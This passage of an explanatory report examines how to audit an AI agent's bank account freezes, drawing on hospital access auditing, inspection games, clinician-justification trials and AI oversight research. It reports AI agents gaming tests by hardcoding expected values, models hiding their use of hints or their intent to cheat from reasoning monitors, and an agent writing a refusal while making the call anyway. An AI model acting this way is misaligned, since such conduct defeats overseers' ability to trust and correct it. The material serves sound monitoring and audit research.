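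Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. They let many employees open patients' records because strict limits could stop a doctor from treating a patient in an emergency. They then check the access log for misuse. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed that software clear any access the hospital already has a reason for on file and leave the rest for people to review.

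If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. An appointment with another doctor would not, because an explanation has to connect the patient to the specific employee who opened the record. Fabbri and LeFevre write each type of connection as a template, a database query that can explain thousands of accesses.

They tested the method on a week's log from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Handwritten templates for appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained 90% of the accesses. Most of these were repeats, in which an employee reopened a record. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first-time accesses, largely because the database listed the doctor but not the nurses.

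So Fabbri and LeFevre had software infer who works together from who opens the same records. It linked two employees more strongly if they had both opened the record of a patient whom few others had looked up. The resulting groups included a recognisable cancer centre and a psychiatric team, along with the medical students on rotation there that week. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94% of accesses on the last day of the log.

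The software could also propose templates by searching for connections that explained at least 1% of first accesses. It produced 277 templates from six days of data, which Fabbri and LeFevre considered few enough for an administrator to check by hand. Once she approved them, she would not have to read the millions of accesses they explain.

Looser connections explain more accesses but are weaker evidence that they were proper. On the last day, the shortest templates the software found, such as a direct appointment, explained 34% of first accesses, while the longest, which used the inferred groups, explained 73%. To look for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre added an equal number of fake accesses, pairing employees with patients at random. When the templates used broad groups and only appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the accesses they explained were real. Adding laboratory,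 medication and radiology records lowered the figure to 66%.

Random pairs are a rather easy test, because a snooping employee doesn't choose patients at random. If a nurse looked up a colleague treated on her own ward, the software would find an explanation. The template for repeat accesses also clears too many, since one improper access would excuse all the later ones, unless the software clears a repeat only when it could explain the first access. Even if the software explained 94% of accesses, up to 270,000 a week would remain, which would take up to 4,500 hours to review at one minute each.

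In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), Fabbri and LeFevre added patients' diagnoses to reduce the number of unexplained accesses. According to a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a commercial successor filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. That is a sales figure, and clearing most accesses doesn't prove that the misuse is among the rest. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists the lack of validated metrics among the main gaps in this early research.

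The bank could likewise have software clear a freeze when the bank's own files support it, whatever reason the agent stated. Fabbri and LeFevre decided not to ask doctors to type a reason for each access because it would burden them too much. An agent can write one with little effort, so the bank can compare the stated reason with the one in its files.

### Which cases to refer, and to whom

Lifting a freeze helps one customer, but finding out why it happened may take an investigation. If an auditor spends eight hours on each of the five freezes that reviewers lift in a day, the audits take 40 hours, more than twice as long as reading the flagged cases. The supervisor therefore needs criteria for referral:

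| Criterion | When the bank might refer | What the criterion misses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The freeze stopped a payroll or lasted over two days | Small errors with a serious cause |
| Novelty | The agent relied on a new policy, model or data source | Old faults that everyone is used to |
| Conflict between reason and log | The agent cites two fraud reports but opened only one | Errors inside the reports |
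| Complaint | The customer disputes the stated grounds | Customers who can't reach the bank or give up |
| Reversal | Reviewers lift a fourth freeze of the same kind in a month | Errors that reviewers don't recognise |

Software can check all 5,000 freezes for written reasons that contradict the log. The bank should refer every contradiction it finds, because each one casts doubt on the written reasons in general. The baker's case would have passed this check, since the agent had opened both reports. The supervisor's conflict of interest over the name-matching tool should be enough for a referral, even if nobody has complained.

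Criteria applied to one case at a time can miss a gradual change. The Mondaq article warns that an agent may drift from its purpose without any visible failure, and advises organisations to track patterns over time. If new businesses rise from 2% to 6% of frozen accounts over six months, the trend deserves an audit even if each freeze looks reasonable.

Some hospitals refer cases because of who is involved. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with the access log to identify employees who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or VIPs. A bank could similarly refer any freeze that an employee asked its AI agent to place on someone at the same address. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, caution that such rules seem logical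 but that researchers have rarely investigated whether they find inappropriate behaviour. A bank can test its own criteria by also referring a few cases at random. If the auditor finds faults as often in the random cases as in the selected ones, the criteria are no better than random selection. Random referrals also prevent the supervisor from deciding alone what the auditor sees.

Who should receive a referral depends on the question it raises. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models this by allowing each auditor to inspect only certain targets, since a person may lack the expertise or authority to inspect others. An internal auditor can compare all freezes based on name matches, but needs an engineer from outside the fraud team to test the tool. Security staff should handle the case if the agent exceeded its permissions, and compliance should handle it if the bank may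 have broken the law. At least one recipient must have the power to suspend a rule during the inquiry, or the agent will keep freezing accounts on the same grounds until the auditor reports.

### Whether audits deter

Among people, an audit can prevent violations as well as find them, because someone who expects to be caught may not break the rule. Researchers study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector who cannot inspect everything faces an inspectee who stands to gain from a violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and stresses the value of "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

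For such an announced audit to deter cheating, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) requires the probability of an audit times the penalty to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. Suppose a bank employee could earn $500 by getting the agent to freeze a rival's account, and would lose $50,000 in pay if an auditor found out. Auditing 1% of freezes is just enough to deter him. If auditors recognise only 60% of the violations they read, the bank has to audit about 1.7%. The employee acts on the probability he believes, so a secret audit deters him less if he underestimates it. False accusations and the cost of auditing reduce the benefit.

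The timing of audits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out when an inspector should use a limited number of visits. In a small version of the game, there are two days, one inspection and one intended violation, and the inspectee loses as much if caught as he gains if he succeeds. If the inspector always comes on the same day, the inspectee commits the violation on the other. Under von Stengel's formula, she inspects on the first day with probability one third and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. If she can commit to this in advance, the inspectee acts legally while she still has an inspection left. A bank known to draw its audit sample only from the morning's freezes has no inspections left for the afternoon, so its audits don't deter violations then.

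In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues ask how an auditor should divide attention between targets, such as patients' records in a hospital. In their solution, the auditor ignores the targets that tempt a violator least and audits the others just enough to make them equally attractive to a violator. They also account for the harm done by harsh punishment, which can make employees fearful and less productive. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many auditees at once and notes that the best strategy is hard to compute even for two. Ignoring the less tempting targets makes sense against a calculating thief but would be a mistake when looking for accidents, because an AI agent can mix up two names in an account that wouldn't tempt a thief.

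An AI agent may not behave like the auditee in these models. Blocki and colleagues assume someone who knows the audit strategy, chooses the violation that benefits them most and is harmed by punishment. The bank's agent has no salary to lose, and the run that froze the baker's account ended before anyone could penalise it. The bank could threaten to retrain or replace the model, but that deters only a model that acts to avoid being retrained or replaced. No penalty deters an honest mistake like the agent's confusion of two people, because the agent wasn't weighing a gain against a risk.

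An agent might still act more carefully if its instructions mention that auditors read one freeze in 50. The theory can't settle this, but the bank could test it by including the notice in half of its runs. Developers can also use audit results in training, rewarding actions that passed and penalising those that failed. This could reduce violations even without deterrence, but if auditors miss nearly half of the violations, the training may also favour ones that are hard to spot.

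The theory fits the bank's employees better. The engineer who sets the threshold for a freeze and the reviewer who accepts 36 records in an hour both have something to lose, and both can learn how often auditors check their work. Blocki and colleagues mention an earlier model of a "break the glass" hospital policy, under which staff may override access rules in an emergency but face an audit when they do. A bank that allows freezes without approval gives its agent similar freedom, so the audit can deter misuse only if the manager who granted that freedom must answer for the result.

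## Experiments on written reasons, by people and by AI models

An audit deters only people who expect one. Requiring a written reason might change behaviour sooner, because the writer has to find an explanation before anyone reads it. Researchers have tested this on doctors in large randomised trials and, more recently, on AI agents. Other experiments test whether the reason a model gives is the one that produced its action.

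### A typed reason for a doubtful antibiotic

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In a trial that JAMA published in 2016, researchers randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different ways of discouraging these prescriptions. All 248 clinicians received training on the guidelines. In some practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for a cold, flu or acute bronchitis then saw a prompt to justify the order in writing.

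In a pilot described in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), the prompt displayed a summary of the guideline, a free-text box for a reason and a warning that other clinicians would see the answer in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the order was the easiest option because the clinician then had nothing to write.

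Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in the practices with this prompt fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. In the control practices, which had only the training, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, so much of the improvement would probably have happened without the prompt. The researchers estimated the prompt's own effect at 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), which is still a large effect for a text box. A University of Southern California article by Hedt and Gersema, *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, gives the difference from the control group as 16 to 18 points, but those figures are the falls within each intervention group.

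The effect disappeared after the researchers removed the prompts. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, checked the practices 12 months later. According to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017), the inappropriate prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% where clinicians used to write justifications and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices, and the two groups no longer differed. (The starting figures differ slightly from the trial's final ones.) For other clinicians, who had received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still below the control group's. The prompt therefore seems to have worked at the moment of ordering without teaching a lasting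 habit, so an organisation that wants the benefit would have to keep the requirement.

The pilot shows how hard it is to separate the effect of writing a justification from the effect of being watched. Among 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% for the 14 who had to write justifications and from 29.4% to 5.9% for the 14 who didn't. Persell, Doctor and their co-authors suspect that the clinicians changed their prescribing because they knew they were in a study, or because they talked to each other.

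Results for other decisions are mixed. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) tested a prompt that asked clinicians to type a reason when they prescribed an opioid for new pain to a patient who had not had one in the past year. The prompt had no statistically significant effect across 48 practices. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.74 (interval 0.46 to 1.18), so the prompt could have halved the odds of a prescription or raised them by nearly a fifth. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20%, but the rate was 3.1%, so there was little prescribing to reduce. The health systems had also asked them not to add a statement to the record when a clinician wrote nothing, so clinicians had less reason to fill in the box than those in the antibiotic trial.

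A trial of unnecessary tests had clearer results. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts plus training with training alone in 60 practices. The prompts lowered prostate testing in men over 75 by 8.7 per 100 patients a year, and urine testing without a specific reason in older women by 5.5. Nearly all the difference in prostate testing arose because testing increased in the practices with training alone but not in those with prompts. Besides asking for a typed reason, the prompts warned of harms, and the prostate prompt told clinicians that most of their colleagues rarely ordered the test, so the trial can't show how much the typed reason contributed. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that prostate testing rose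 again in the year after the prompts stopped, while urine testing stayed low.

Researchers are still testing such prompts. In a newer opioid trial, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, only prescriptions for patients at elevated risk trigger the prompts. Like the bank's triage, this limits the writing to the cases most likely to need it.

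### What the doctors wrote

None of these trials needed good explanations to succeed. The 2022 study *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians typed to justify opioids, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests. The reasons averaged 29 characters. Some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". One clinician wrote that they were covering for another doctor, and versions of "benefits outweigh risk" were common. A few reasons were informative. For a prostate test, for example, one clinician mentioned bone pain, an earlier abnormal result and suspected metastatic cancer.

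Three physicians rated each reason for clinical appropriateness and judged 65% of them "uncertain". They had to discuss 70% of the reasons before agreeing on a category. The raters saw only the typed text, not the rest of the patient's record, so "uncertain" does not mean that the decision was wrong. But the result suggests that reading the stated reason alone may not be enough to review a high-impact action.

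Some of these texts came from a pilot for the trial that later reduced prostate and urine testing. Clinicians in the pilot gave a reason for only 21% of the alerts. For the rest, they may have cancelled the order or left the box empty. Requiring a reason can therefore change what people do even when it gives a reviewer little to read. The written reasons are also a biased sample, because doctors who cancel an order when they can't think of a justification leave no text.

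The written reasons can still help an organisation improve its rules. If doctors keep citing the same diagnosis and it is a good reason, the study suggests adding it to the list that suppresses the alert. The bank could do the same if supervisors kept lifting freezes for the same reason, such as a farmer's annual harvest sale.

### When expecting to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify a decision. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. Accountability works best if people know they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask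 and is interested in how people reached their decision.

When these conditions change, the same duty can do harm. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend themselves, and may become more certain of a mistake. Tetlock told The Atlantic's Julie Beck that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

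In *Do the Right Thing*, staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress either the most accurate information or what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to.

The antibiotic prompt came late by this standard, because the doctor had already chosen the drug. It may have worked because the doctor could still cancel the order without explanation. If doctors had also had to record a reason for a cancelled order, more of them might have defended their first choice.

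The research is most useful to the bank in designing the supervisor's part of the record. She should know before she opens a case that she will have to explain her decision, and the form should ask what she checked as well as what she decided. If she knows that her manager dislikes lifting freezes, her written reasons will probably start to favour keeping freezes in place. Singapore's guidance rightly has the approver write a justification before accepting or rejecting a high-risk action.

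### Agents that must state a reason before acting

The doctors' prompt combined a reminder of the rule, a short pause and the prospect of colleagues reading the answer. The bank can easily include the reminder in an agent's instructions, but the agent has no reputation among colleagues to protect. Writing a reason might work like the pause. A language model produces each word based on the text before it, so a reason written before a command can influence the command. This might make the agent reconsider, or it might commit the agent to what it was about to do.

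One test suggests that commitment is a real danger. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, gave agents 720 requests in settings such as banking and healthcare and counted the tools they called beyond those strictly necessary. A customer who asks for her balance needs one lookup, and an agent that also fetches her card details has read private data for no reason. The researchers then gave four models different instructions and tested them on the less precise requests:

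| Instruction to the agent | Tools called per tool needed | Categories of private data read unnecessarily, per request | Needed tools called |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 2.26 | 94% |
| Justify each planned call | 2.42 | 2.46 | 96% |
| Remove unnecessary calls | 1.74 | 1.43 | 91% |
| Justify, then remove | 1.68 | 1.29 | 89% |

Asking only for reasons increased unnecessary access to private data by 9%, while asking the agent to remove unneeded calls reduced it by 36%. Zhang and colleagues think the models treated a reason as permission to go ahead. Asking the agent to restate the user's intention before acting didn't help either. The doctors' prompt was closer to the last row of the table, since doctors were asked for a reason and could easily drop the order. A bank should probably also ask its agent for a reason and tell it to abandon any freeze it can't support from the file.

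The comparison is limited because the benchmark counts a tool as unnecessary unless the user's literal words require it. When people judged a sample of these extra calls, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. The test also concerned reading data, and an agent might behave differently before an action that locks a customer out of her account.

The reasons may help a reviewer even if they don't restrain the agent. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built software that blocks an agent's command until the model states what type of action it is and why. The types include collecting information, making a lasting change and undoing an earlier one. The software then compares the files before and after the command. If the agent calls a command read-only but a file changes, the software records a contradiction.

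They tested it on programming tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. The honest response is to report the faulty test. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49 of them. Two human raters found that the stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs, or 90%. One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". In the other five runs, the reason described only a problem with the test or was too general to reveal the cheating.

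That is much better than the doctors' texts would suggest, but the result has limits. The experiment had no comparison group working without the requirement to give reasons, so it doesn't show whether the requirement made cheating rarer or whether an ordinary transcript would have revealed just as much. The raters assessed only runs in which the agent had cheated, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often they would have wrongly reported cheating in other runs. The agents also had little reason to hide anything, because the software recorded problems without acting on them.

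The automatic comparison caught 3 of the 49 runs, all of which the agents had disclosed anyway. Most cheating went through a file-editing tool for which the software assigns the type itself, so the agent made no claim that could be checked. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that requiring agents to state a type for file edits would close that gap. Their software also rejects any reason shorter than 20 characters, but this is a weak test of quality because "Benefits outweigh risk", at 22 characters, would pass.

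An agent's written reason can also contradict its action within a single run. *Before Retrieval Begins (2026)* cites work by Cartagena and Teixeira showing that an agent may write a refusal and make the prohibited call anyway. A reviewer who read only the text would conclude that the agent hadn't made the call, so she also needs the platform's log.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a design in which a written reason, however good, can never give the agent permission it didn't already have. The design turns the reason into separate claims about the user's request, the account, the policy and the expected effect, and a server compares each claim with its own data. A contradiction blocks the action, uncertainty sends it to a person, and the action can proceed only if the claims match.

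In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the system gave the intended result every time and let through none of the 96 serious contradictions. These scenarios test whether the software follows its specification, which is easier than catching mistakes in real use. In an exploratory test with claims written by actual models, there was agreement on 156 of 224. The design would stop a freeze that cites a fraud report the bank doesn't have, but it would let the baker's freeze through if the server relied on the same name-matching tool as the agent.

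### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

A reason can be unfaithful even if the facts it cites are true. Suppose the agent cites two genuine fraud reports but would have frozen the account without them, because the baker's surname resembles those of earlier suspects. A reviewer who looks up the reports finds nothing wrong, and the bank keeps freezing the accounts of people with similar surnames.

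Researchers look for this kind of gap by planting a cue that they control:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again with an added hint, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the question is different.
4. They read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

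The faithfulness score is the share of these changed answers for which the model writes that it used the hint. Some answers would have changed by chance, so careful researchers also estimate how often that happens and correct for it. Researchers usually examine the model's chain of thought, which it writes while working towards an answer. A justification written for a supervisor is shorter and addressed to a reader, so it could well reveal less.

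Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 on models now long out of date. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models that reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a planted cue to a wrong answer earned full marks. The models learned to exploit the cue in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

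A reasonable objection to these experiments is that a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to reason through them in text. The models then nearly always revealed that they had used the hints. This suggests that the chain of thought is more informative when an action depends on long calculation than when the model can decide with little reasoning.

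An account freeze is closer to the second kind, because an agent can react to a surname without working through any steps. An agent that traces money through nine accounts probably has to write down its steps, and a reviewer can follow them.

Experiments without a planted hint find far lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out before another and whether the second came out before the first. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have relied on the dates it cites. Rates ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates aren't directly comparable with the planted-hint scores, because they cover all the questions, while the planted-hint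 scores cover only cases in which something improper had already influenced the answer. A bank could find that a model's stated reasons are usually accurate, and inaccurate mainly when the real reason is improper.

All of these models are more than a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. A bank that had found its agent's reasons faithful would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models. It could add its own cue, such as an irrelevant note about a customer's neighbourhood, to a few hundred test cases and check whether the agent's reasons mention the note when it affects a decision.

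### Training a model to confess

OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. They reported in 2025 that, under a strong penalty, the model learned to hide the intention but kept cheating. A bank that penalised its agent for admitting to weak grounds could likewise end up with an agent that still acts on weak grounds but no longer admits it.

OpenAI then tried to reward honesty separately from performance. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its usual answer with a confession, which lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, reports whether it followed them and mentions any doubts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it can lower the answer's score. The model therefore loses nothing by admitting a fault, whereas an employee who admits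 a bad decision might miss a promotion.

Across tests that the researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of all cases and misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, 22% of its misbehaviour would go unconfessed.

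Confessions could help most with triage after an action. The bank could send every freeze with a confessed fault to a reviewer, and producing the extra text would take little compute. But the method works only if the model recognises that it did something wrong. The agent that froze the baker's account mistook two people for one, so it would have honestly reported that it had followed the policy.

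### Replay as a substitute for memory

The supervisor can have an engineer replay Friday's action, since she can't ask the agent what it was thinking at the time. The engineer restores the saved context, changes a single fact and runs the model many times. If the agent froze the account because of the fraud reports, as it says, removing the reports should make freezes much rarer.

The engineer starts with the model version, instructions, policy and documents that the platform saved on Friday. She rewinds to the point before the agent opened the fraud reports, and connects the agent to simulated tools so that it can't freeze a real account. She runs the unchanged context 100 times to learn how often the agent freezes the account at all. Then she repeats this with one change at a time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

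| Context | Freezes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As saved on Friday | 92 |
| Fraud reports replaced with reports on a clearly different person | 31 |
| Large deposit replaced with an ordinary one | 85 |
| Baker's surname and address replaced | 90 |

These results would partly support the agent's stated reason. Changing the reports lowers the rate by 61 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The size of the deposit, which the agent also cited, may have had little or no effect, since a difference of 7 points is within the margin of error. The baker's surname shows no clear effect, though it could have a small one. If the rate had stayed at 92 without the fraud reports and fallen to 40 with a different surname, the bank would have found a serious problem that it could not have found by reading the written reason.

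*From Evidence to Action (2026)* describes experiments close to this idea, in which researchers controlled what evidence an agent could find before it took an action with external effects, such as a refund. Agents sometimes retrieved relevant information and acted even though the decisive evidence was missing. An agent may also issue a permissible refund without establishing that it is permissible, so a correct result doesn't prove that the agent had grounds for it. The researchers' software checks recorded runs against the evidence required, without reading the model's hidden reasoning. This takes less computation than a replay because it doesn't run the model again, but it can't show which piece of evidence determined the agent's decision.

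The most obvious limit of replay is randomness. A model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same context can lead to a freeze in one run and a phone call to the customer in the next. A single replay proves almost nothing. With 100 runs per version, the engineer can detect a large effect, but if the true rates were 92% and 88%, she would need about 430 runs of each version to reduce the margin of error to 4 points. Setting the model to choose its most likely words reduces the variation but doesn't remove the underlying tendency. Zhang and colleagues found that agents read about as much unnecessary data at three different settings for randomness.

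Even a precise rate only describes what the model tends to do in that situation, and Friday's run may have been unusual. If the agent freezes the account in only 3 of 100 replays of the original context, the supervisor learns that the freeze was rare but not what caused it. To study these rare cases, the engineer would have to run the model thousands of times and compare the few runs that end in a freeze.

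Removing a fact is also difficult. If the agent has already noted that "the sender appears in two fraud reports", the model may rely on that note even after the reports are deleted, so the engineer has to remove every later mention, including the written reason itself. If the engineer removes too much, the model may treat the obvious gap as suspicious or look for the missing document. Replacing the reports with plausible ones about someone else is usually a fairer test.

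The deposit and the reports may also each be enough to make the agent freeze the account. Removing only one then changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She can catch this mistake by removing both at once.

The environment is also hard to reproduce. By Monday a clerk may have corrected the fraud reports, so the simulated tools have to return Friday's copies. But in the replay the agent may ask for something it didn't ask for the first time, such as the sender's date of birth, and the platform will have no saved answer. The engineer can make one up, or stop the run and count it separately. If many runs have to be stopped, the comparison becomes unreliable.

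Replay needs modest resources if the bank uses it only for referred cases. Reviewers lift five freezes a day, and running four versions of each context 100 times would take 2,000 runs, a small addition for an agent that takes a million actions a day. The main requirement is the engineer's time, because someone has to decide which facts to change and check that the changed file still makes sense.

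All of this requires the original model. If the supplier has retired it, the bank can replay the case only on a successor, and the result shows how the successor behaves. Some suppliers also withhold the model's full chain of thought from customers, so the bank may be unable to restore the full context. A bank that wants to rely on replay should negotiate access to old versions for at least as long as customers can bring a complaint, and save the complete context of every freeze when it happens.

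## Experiments on reviewers, human and AI

Saved records and truthful reasons are useful only if the reviewer notices problems. In the calculations for the bank, reviewers were assumed to recognise 60% of the wrongful freezes they read. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested people who approved an agent's commands one at a time, and those people caught a much smaller share of the problems. An AI reviewer, a model that checks another model's actions and can flag or block them, caught far more.

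### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compares the prompts with auto mode.

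A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether the AI reviewer would block the same commands.

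The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that 800 commands were ones only the AI reviewer blocked, and 6 were ones only the testers blocked. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

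If either the testers or the AI reviewer could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the AI reviewer alone. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers mostly didn't. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands, and at that rate they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 that the AI reviewer allowed. They blocked only six, which suggests that the commands the AI reviewer allowed also looked less alarming to people.

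Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment at random. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the later group may also have included more people who click through prompts without reading, since they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

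Anthropic sells the product that scored best, and it gives no false alarm rate for this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result, because in a separate test on the company's own traffic, an earlier version of the AI reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. However, Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of such prompts too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people down, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

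The danger was also meant to be obvious. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that were deliberately unclear about how much the user had authorised. It missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported for real use. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think the results conflict. A bank should still expect an AI reviewer to do worse on doubtful freezes than on obviously wrong ones.

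The experiment's most important limit for the bank is that it tested only approval before an action. A tester saw one command in the middle of other work, whereas the supervisor who reads the baker's case on Monday has ten minutes, saved copies of the fraud reports and possibly a complaint from the baker. The 13.6% is a good reason not to ask staff to approve 5,000 freezes a day as they arrive, but it can't replace the 60% in the calculations for review afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

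### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the supervisor would if she upheld the baker's freeze because the agent's reason sounded convincing. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for instance by assuming that every freeze the triage software cleared was justified.

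In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both over-reliance on a machine and failure to check its advice to how people allocate limited attention. If they are right, a shorter queue will probably help a reviewer more than a reminder to be careful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If the bank's reviewers can uphold a freeze with one click but must fill in a form to lift it, some customers will stay locked out because lifting the freeze takes more work.

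Researchers disagree about how strong automation bias is among professionals. A 2025 review, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that did find it under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. So Anthropic's paid testers may have been more careless than a bank's fraud staff would be.

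Reviewers can miss faults even when they take care. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more found fewer of the errors planted in its reasoning. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. This study is closer to the supervisor's job than the first, because participants could examine what the agent had produced.

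### What explanations do to a reviewer

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also persuade her that checking is unnecessary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who couldn't easily check the answers for themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with an AI system's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations:

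| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

(Palod and colleagues don't list the share of wrong answers rejected, but it follows from the other two columns because half the answers were wrong.)

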